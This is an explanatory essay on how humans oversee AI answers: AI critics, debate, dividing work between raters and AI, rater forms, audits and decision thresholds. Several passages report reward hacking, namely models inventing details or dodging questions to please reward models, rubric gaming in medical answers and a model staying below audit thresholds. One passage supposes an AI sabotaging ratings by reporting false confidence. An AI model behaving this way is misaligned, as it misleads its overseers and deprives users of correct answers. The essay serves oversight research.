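In the first large test of AI critiques, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues showed people summaries of texts with criticisms written by a model. According to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), these people found about 50% more flaws than people without help. The increase was largest for minor flaws, though the number of serious flaws reported also rose, and people gave the summaries lower ratings. The longer lists of flaws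 and lower ratings could reflect better judgment, but they could also mean that people had simply become harder to please.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used a firmer standard, subtle bugs that they paid programmers to insert into code written by ChatGPT. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find the bugs. It caught many more of them than human reviewers did, although the reviewers spent around 50 minutes on each program. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

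CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Longer lists of problems were more likely to include both the real bug and an imaginary one. The researchers could trade missed bugs against false ones by changing how much the system rewarded length, much as a judge does by moving the cut-off. Training also improved CriticGPT's skill, since one version found more of the naturally occurring bugs and invented fewer than a version of ChatGPT with similar training.

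Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's list often deleted items and less often added any. Their critiques were about as complete as the model's own, and they caught more bugs than people working alone. They also reported more false bugs than people working alone, though fewer than the model did. Every program in these tests contained a known bug, so the results don't show how often a reviewer given a list of false bugs would reject a correct program.

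McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater read the critique and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. This difference may overstate how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out as faulty, which were probably worse to begin with. Reading a criticism may also have made the second raters more suspicious, and nobody had established which answers were really wrong.

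An aid can even make people doubt right answers without making them doubt wrong ones. In the experiment with GPT-4's answers on law, surgery and Lojban, Recchia and colleagues found that people who received the guiding questions moved less towards GPT-4's answer than people who didn't when it was right, but just as far towards it when it was wrong.

Evidence on more recent AI critics comes from scientific reviewing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI, a large AI conference, where people who commented on the AI reviews praised them for finding technical mistakes that human reviewers had overlooked. But *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that the latest models draw most of their criticism from the appendix, where human reviewers look less. If a detailed AI critique influences which issues human supervisors attend to, as a small study in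 *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests, supervisors may spend time checking complaints about the appendix and have less left for the main argument.

Tests with planted errors may also overstate how well critics find real ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every AI reviewing system did worse on real mistakes in papers than on contradictions that a model had inserted. Raters thought a third of the 50 insertions they examined didn't fit the neighbouring sentences, which may have made them easier to spot.

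### Finding the real flaw

Most experiments on aids record only whether the judge's final verdict was right. A judge who rejects a flawed proof because of a step that is actually sound is scored as correct, even though the same reasoning would lead them to reject a good proof. *FindTheFlaws* is a collection of test material meant to expose such mistakes. Each solution comes with an expert's verdict, and most flawed ones also come with a description of what is wrong.

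Recchia and colleagues obtained the errors in several ways. For medicine, they chose exam questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, and clinicians explained the faults in its reasoning. For mathematics, GPT-4 inserted an error into a correct solution, and the researchers checked and revised the result. For graduate-level science, 20 specialists, most with PhDs, wrote or edited flawed solutions so that a non-expert with internet access would believe them. For programming, GPT-4 put bugs into working programs, and the researchers kept only the bugs that made a program fail its tests and that GPT-4 then failed to detect. For law, surgery and Lojban, models generated arguments for both answers to each question, and experts marked every sentence.

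A model, or a human expert for comparison, first says whether a solution is correct and then names the flaw if there is one. Recchia and colleagues score the first task with F1, which combines the trustworthiness of acceptances, *P*, with the share of right solutions accepted, *H*:

F1 = 2*PH* / (*P* + *H*)

F1 depends on the base rate, so the table includes the score of a judge who accepts everything. The other scores come from *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper.

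| Material | F1, best model | F1, experts | F1, accepting everything | Flaw named, best model | Flaw named, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | – | 0.67 | 69% | – |
| Mathematics and related fields | 0.87 | – | 0.67 | 87% | – |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 77% | 60% |
| Law, by sentence | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 82% | 59% |
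| Lojban, by sentence | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery, by sentence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 82% | 85% |

The best models from 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken, matched or beat the experts on most of this material. The medical comparison exaggerates the models' lead because it rests on one clinician, and the clinicians who prepared the material each agreed with the exam's answer key on only 51 to 59% of the questions.

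Recognising that something is wrong and identifying the fault turned out to be partly separate abilities. On the science questions, GPT-4o was close to the better models at recognising that something was wrong, but clearly behind them at identifying the fault. A critic with this weakness could lead a judge to reject right answers because of mistaken criticisms, or to reject wrong answers only by luck.

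Arguments about a program may be no easier to judge than the program itself. Programmers scored 0.98 when they judged programs and 0.89 when they judged arguments about whether the programs worked, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because the mix of right and wrong items differed. The hardest arguments to judge had the right verdict but a bad reason. For example, the program was faulty, but the argument placed the fault in the wrong line. The best model could explain what was wrong with such an argument 40% of the time, and programmers could do so 26% of the time. Some of these failures may be reasonable disagreements about how to describe a fault. Still, critics seem especially hard to correct when their verdict is right but their explanation is wrong.

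### Letting two models argue

A single critic has no opponent who might expose a false objection. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method in 2018, called debate, that adds an opponent. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a human judge decides who is right. The proposal assumes that refuting a false claim is easier than defending it. If so, the honest debater should have an advantage, and models trained to win debates should learn to be honest.

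Recchia and colleagues describe a case in which this could fail. Suppose a model has to convince a judge which word is most likely to come next in a text. It may have derived the answer from thousands of statistical patterns that it can't explain. If another word is easier to argue for, the model is more likely to win the debate by choosing that word.

Early experiments with debate had mixed results. Short debates did not help people answer questions about stories they hadn't read. In longer debates in 2023, mostly between experienced student debaters who could quote from the story, judges were right 84% of the time. Bowman reports in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that judges did significantly better with debate than with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an answer. He also reports that when AI debaters were trained to persuade an AI judge, the judge's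 accuracy rose from 73% to 78% even as the dishonest side became more persuasive.

Consultancy is easy to beat, because it usually makes the expert defend the wrong answer half the time. Someone using an AI system normally sees the system's best answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which an oversight method had beaten showing people that answer. In their own test, people questioned an older model. Those who also read its arguments for both options did slightly better than the rest (73% against 69%), but no better than the model alone.

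The newest experiments with people are more favourable, with reservations. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy after consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used unfamiliar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

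The second experiment's design rules out general suspicion as an explanation, because doubting both statements equally can't favour the true one. But guessing could still explain much of the gain. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, and the group began below chance. If the debate had merely shaken everyone's beliefs and left them guessing, accuracy would have risen to 50%, which alone would account for more than half of the observed gain. If the percentages come from 92 judges, the smallest number that fits them, the final 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. The debate did correct some mistaken beliefs, but it left these judges far from reliable.

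Replacing the human judge with a weaker model does not reliably solve the problem. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite work in which training through debate improved mathematical accuracy but taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Which answers should people judge?

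If an AI system judges most answers better than people do, people may be most useful on the remaining ones. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, argue for combining two methods. In "rater assistance", an AI system helps a person judge. In "hybridization", the AI and the person work separately, and each question goes to whichever is more likely to get it right. They argue that people and AI systems have different strengths, so dividing the work well should give better results than either alone.

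Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked raters to classify 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker with web search also judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by how much its verdicts agreed. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of the raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

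They then tried nine ways of showing people the AI's work on the difficult sentences. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, had explained that the average result isn't enough, because an assistant can raise overall accuracy while making people worse whenever it is wrong. This happened when raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. They were right up to 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71% unaided, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and selected quotations worked best. Accuracy rose to 79% where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and was no lower than without help where it was wrong (64% against 62%). Showing two opposing AI reports, a simple form of debate, neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because raters skipped the long text.

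These figures separate cases by whether the AI was right, not by whether the sentence was true, so they don't show whether raters with quotations caught more false sentences, rejected fewer true ones, or both. If most of the difficult sentences were false, raters would have raised the average just by being more suspicious.

The combined system reached 91.3% with quotations and majority voting. Practice may explain part of the improvement over 89.3%, because some of the raters who saw quotations had taken part in earlier rounds, while the unaided raters in the comparison were new to the task. In a later round, the combined system reached 90.3% with practised, unaided raters. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full report with its verdict and confidence made people significantly worse at the task.

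The results supported dividing the work between people and the AI more than they supported the aid, but the possible gain is limited. Based on the published rates, the AI made about 236 errors, about 111 of them among the 280 sentences that people judged. More than half of its errors were on sentences where it was confident, which no person saw, so even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5%. Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably makes the gain look slightly larger than it would be on new sentences.

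Other evidence suggests that such gains are hard to get. A review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Jain and colleagues, combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They typically did worse when the AI was better than the people. The CriticGPT teams didn't catch more bugs than CriticGPT alone either. Dividing the work by confidence also requires an AI that is less confident when it is wrong, and GPT-5-mini didn't meet this requirement in the experiment with two candidate answers.

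Bridgers and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even if AI systems become better raters, partly because only people can say what people value. A commenter on their post objected that people's answers about values are inconsistent and depend on the question's framing. The commenter argued that if an AI could accurately predict a human committee's decision, the committee wouldn't need to meet. Bridgers and colleagues replied that someone would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate. This dispute about values matters less for questions of fact, where people's approval doesn't make an answer right.

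Their other reason also applies to facts. A capable AI might sabotage the ratings, and people provide a check that doesn't depend on its honesty. But sending people only the low-confidence cases weakens that check, because the AI could hide an error from human raters by reporting high confidence.

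## How should people be asked to judge answers beyond their expertise?

Developers also have to decide which responses raters can choose from. If a form offers only "right" and "wrong", a rater who has checked a calculation and a rater who has just noticed nothing odd will both tick "right". The responses on offer, how developers measure raters and when they act on a doubt all affect what a model learns from the ratings.

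### What should raters be able to say?

Suppose an AI system says how much of a medicine to give a child who weighs 12 kg. A useful form would offer four responses:

| Response | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and here is the flaw | The answer multiplies 12 by 15 mg and gets 280 mg | Rejection, once someone confirms the flaw |
| Right, and I could show it | The rater looked up the dose and redid the multiplication | Acceptance |
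| No flaw found | The multiplication is correct, but the rater doesn't know if 15 mg per kg is the right dose | Acceptance only as far as this rater usually notices flaws |
| Cannot tell | The dose depends on a kidney condition the rater has never heard of | Neither; someone else should judge the answer |

Using a single approval box for both "no flaw found" and "right, and I could show it" can reward a model for being hard to check. Suppose a model writes 100 answers that show their working, 10 of them wrong, and 100 that only state a conclusion, 30 of them wrong. A rater finds nine of the 10 errors in the first group but only five of the 30 in the second, and so approves 91 answers with working and 95 without. Training on these approvals will favour leaving out the working, although this triples the error rate. With separate boxes, the rater can mark 90 of the answers with working as demonstrably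 right and the 95 bare conclusions as "no flaw found". The developer can then reward the bare conclusions less, since only 70 of the 95 are right.

People who report finding no flaw in an answer may have checked very little. In a study by Wen and colleagues, student programmers judging code wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complex inputs such as large numbers.

Naming the flaw also makes a rejection more useful to the model. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had an AI system put errors into good answers. One change removed the condition from a database command, so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with different amounts of help:

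| What the model was told | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 49% |
| The answer is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What is wrong with it | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Nearly all of these answers were wrong and the feedback was accurate, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm feedback would do if it described a flaw that wasn't there. Asking raters for a flaw makes acceptance the default, so those who suspect an error they can't locate should be able to choose "cannot tell" and describe their suspicion.

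Raters may give reasons that weren't behind their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify their choices. On 200 occasions, the justification page presented the rejected response as the chosen one, and participants missed the swap 91% of the time. The page showed only one response, so this was partly a test of memory for unfamiliar text. Still, the result is a good reason to have raters mark the faulty sentence as they give their verdict, instead of explaining their choice on a later page. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose.

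People can get AI help after committing to their own judgment. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), raters first submitted their own labels and reasons, then saw an AI-written comparison of the two responses and could revise. This preserves their unaided judgments, but they may still defer to the AI when they revise.

### Should raters be allowed to say "cannot tell"?

People tend to skip hard questions. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) analyses data in which ten people sorted 2,999 consumer complaints by product. Individual raters answered between 75% and 97% of the time. The response rate was 97% on the tenth of complaints that were easiest for a statistical model and 83% on the hardest tenth. If developers discard skipped items, they lose a disproportionate number of hard cases. The *PrivacyAlign* researchers reviewed every "unsure" label and dropped the ones they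 confirmed, which keeps guesses out of the data but may also remove too many hard cases.

"Cannot tell" is also different from a tie. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding pairs of equally good responses can make a model rely less on irrelevant features. But a rater who can't tell two answers apart may be looking at a right one and a wrong one.

The main argument against offering a "don't know" option is that it lets people avoid the effort of answering. *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* reports nine experiments in household surveys, in which a no-opinion option attracted mostly respondents with the least education, the paper's measure of cognitive skills. They may have been avoiding effort, but on questions of fact, people who know less should also say "don't know" more often.

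A similar doubt applies to AI raters. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" as an option to a set of true-or-false logic questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose it 42% of the time. Without that option, the model had answered 78% of the questions correctly. After replacing "Unknown" with a random word, the researchers concluded that the extra option itself triggered the abstentions, whatever it was called. The 42% rate alone could have reflected real uncertainty, since someone who knew 57% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 78%.

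Payment can discourage both lazy abstentions and guesses. Under the scheme in *Double or Nothing* (2014), a worker might start with 10 cents, and the amount doubles for each of three hidden test questions answered correctly. A wrong answer to any of them reduces the payment to zero and a skipped one leaves it unchanged, so workers should answer only when more than 50% sure. If raters can only accept or reject, one verdict always has at least a 50% chance of being correct, so the scheme would need a higher cut-off. If each correct answer multiplied the payment by 1.25 instead of 2, raters should answer only when more than 80% sure.

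Wen and colleagues deliberately did the opposite. Their programmers earned $9 for a fully confident verdict that was correct, $1 for one that was wrong, and $2 for saying they were unsure. Someone with no idea whether a program worked would average $5 by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these confidence ratings as probabilities, and the scheme may explain some of the programmers' confident mistakes.

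### How many known answers does it take to measure a rater?

Mixing in answers that the developer already knows to be right or wrong shows how often a rater catches errors and how often they reject right answers. With *n* known wrong answers and a catch rate of *k*, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[*k*(1 − *k*)/*n*]

and the same formula applies to wrongful rejections of known right answers.

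| Known answers of each kind | Margin on a 45% catch rate | Margin on a 10% rate of wrongful rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | ±8 points |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±4 points |
| 800 | ±3 points | ±2 points |

With 50 known wrong answers, the developer can say only that the catch rate is probably between 31% and 59%. Even 200 leave much uncertainty about how far to trust a rejection. If a tenth of all answers are wrong, 33% of this rater's rejections are correct. That share would be 45% if the true rate of wrongful rejection were 6%, and 26% if it were 14%. Uncertainty about the catch rate matters less here, because catch rates from 38% to 52% would put the share of correct rejections between 30% and 37%. A developer who mainly wants to know whether to trust rejections should therefore include more known right answers than known wrong ones.

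A rater who spends three minutes on each answer needs 20 hours to judge 400 answers already known to be right or wrong. Twenty raters who each judge ten right and ten wrong answers give a fair estimate of the group's average, but the estimate of how often any one person rejects wrong answers has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points.

It is hard to choose suitable wrong answers for testing raters. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and a set of errors found by the developer's staff leaves out those that both staff and raters miss. The best test items are probably real AI answers that raters accepted and an expert later refuted. Developers also need to replace the test items as the model changes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic checkers, mentions a checker whose catch rate fell from 68% to 17% as the model it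 was checking became stronger. The review recommends using the model's own answers to measure how often a checker accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones, at both the start and end of training.

Published studies often fall short of this. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major papers on RLHF don't report how often raters agreed with each other. Agreement is itself a weaker check than accuracy on known answers. The choice of raters can also affect the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from a dataset, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, but without known answers, nobody can tell whether the new verdicts are better.

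### How much doubt should lead to a rejection?

The right amount of doubt depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *M* the cost of a missed error and *R* the cost of a wrongful rejection. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of *pM*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*. Rejecting is better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*R*, or

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *M*)

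If missing an error about a child's dose is 19 times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, the developer should reject the answer when the chance of an error exceeds 5%. For a list of café names, losing a good name might be four times as bad as keeping a useless one, which the owner can ignore. A name should then be rejected only if it is more than 80% likely to be useless.

When a tenth of answers are wrong, the rater whose rejections are correct 33% of the time still accepts answers that have a 6% chance of being wrong. The dose is therefore too risky to accept, and the café name is worth keeping, whatever this rater says. Asking the rater would affect the decision only if the threshold for rejecting an answer were between a 6% and a 33% chance of error, for example when a missed error is four times as bad as a wrongful rejection.

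A developer who can't trust either verdict can pay for a better one. Suppose that the expense of asking a pharmacist is half as bad as a wrongful rejection, and that the pharmacist always settles the matter. For the dose, it is then best to accept the answer if the chance of error is below 2.6%, reject it if the chance is above 50%, and ask the pharmacist otherwise. The chance of error is between those limits after either of this rater's verdicts, so it is best to ask the pharmacist in both cases. A verdict of "right, and I could show it" might bring the chance of error below 2.6%, but "no flaw found" from this rater would not.

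Raters should probably report what they found and let the developer decide how much evidence is enough to accept or reject an answer. Otherwise, a cautious rater and a relaxed one will give different verdicts on the same evidence, and nobody can reuse their ratings for a purpose where wrongly accepting or rejecting an answer does more or less harm. However, a nurse rating medical answers may know better than the developer which errors are dangerous, so the form should ask separately how serious each flaw is.

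### Expert rubrics

Many recent medical evaluations collect this kind of detail through rubrics, lists of criteria that an answer meets or fails. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 criteria to grade Google's AI-written medical summaries, and 30% of them described content to avoid. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), clinicians weighted each criterion from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and a second clinician reviewed the list. Three AI models also graded the answers. When at least two of them disagreed with the expert's grade, the expert reconsidered it and made the final decision. This should catch careless slips, but it can't catch mistakes that the expert and the models share, and experts may change correct grades to match the models.

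Adding up the weights also lets a model make up for a dangerous omission with easy points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on summed medical criteria. Its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The researchers had also edited the untrained model's answers. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, while naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3.

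To fix this, they grouped related criteria and awarded points only if an answer met all of them. Each group also had a "failure clause", which cancelled the group's points if the answer had a fault such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. An AI judge did the scoring, so the figures only approximate clinical quality. Even so, when a missed error is 19 times as bad as a wrongful rejection, it makes sense for a serious flaw to outweigh any number of minor merits.

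### What happens to errors that raters cannot see?

Training on human verdicts changes which errors remain. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and that raters can see what is wrong with half of those and never reject a right answer. They remove 15 answers and keep 85, of which 15 are wrong. The error rate falls from 30% to 18%, but these raters can't catch any of the remaining errors. If the developer trains the model on the 85 answers and asks the same raters to judge the result, they may approve all of its answers.

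If raters accept right answers and hidden errors equally often, further training of this kind will keep the ratio of right answers to hidden errors at 70 to 15. The ratio worsens if raters find the errors more appealing. Suppose raters accept 98% of the hidden errors but only 90% of the right answers, perhaps because right answers contain more awkward qualifications. If the model produces each kind of answer in proportion to how often raters accepted it in the previous round, a third of its answers will be wrong after ten rounds.

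*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in small language models trained with automatic reward models that couldn't check facts. One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail. Language models trained with it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97 to 100% of tests, compared with 83 to 95% before training. They were neither clearly rewarded nor penalized for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, and they didn't do it more often after training.

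Another reward model gave higher scores to responses that displayed diligence. Language models trained with it left 67 to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Asking raters only to find flaws could have the same effect, since they would find little to reject in a response that makes no definite claim. The form should therefore also have raters mark whether the response answers the question.

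Feedback from ordinary users has similar problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users of one chatbot often skipped the thumbs-up on clarifying questions and gave it at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. The developers did not train directly on predicted thumbs-ups and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

The kind of error a checker makes can matter more than how often it errs. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 86% to 0.6%. In another, researchers reversed the rewards on a random 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72%, compared with 76% without the errors. A model could learn to exploit human raters' trust in a confident tone much as it exploited the word "python".

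### Audits and new checks

The raters in the example would approve all 85 answers whether or not 15 of them were wrong, so more ratings from them can't reveal the hidden errors. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a general version of this for automatic checkers in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. No analysis of the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the rejection of right answers, unless it includes further information about which answers are correct.

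They then tested audits on a small model that had to replace digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a wrong answer that would pass. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were right. When a perfect auditor examined a random quarter of the accepted answers and training penalised the errors found, 95.2% were right. Real audits will probably help less, because in this test every hidden error was of the same kind and the auditor never made mistakes.

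Audits should cover answers that raters accepted as well as disputed ones. If 15 of every 85 accepted answers are wrong, an expert who examines 20 at random has a 98% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% are wrong, the expert would need to examine about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

Wang and colleagues compared ways of auditing a model's answers, with stronger reward models as the auditors. They audited 2%, 5% or 20% of answers and set larger penalties when audits were rarer, to keep the expected penalty the same. Frequent audits with mild penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones. AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 71% of the time with 20% audits, and 67% of the time with either 2% audits or none. Audits aimed at suspicious answers were about as effective per audit as random ones. Weak evidence also suggested that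 the model had learned to stay just below the threshold that triggered the targeted audits, which is a reason to keep at least some audits random.

Developers can also use audits to decide which checks to change. If an expert finds that ten of the 15 hidden errors come from an outdated dosing table, raters can start comparing doses with the current one. They would then catch those ten, leaving five wrong answers among 75, or 7%. Critiques and specialists from other fields can expose further errors. The model may still find new weaknesses in the improved checks. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which this happened. Retraining an AI judge on phrases that had fooled it cut its mistaken acceptances during training from an average of 655 to 42. But a new search found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31% of the time.
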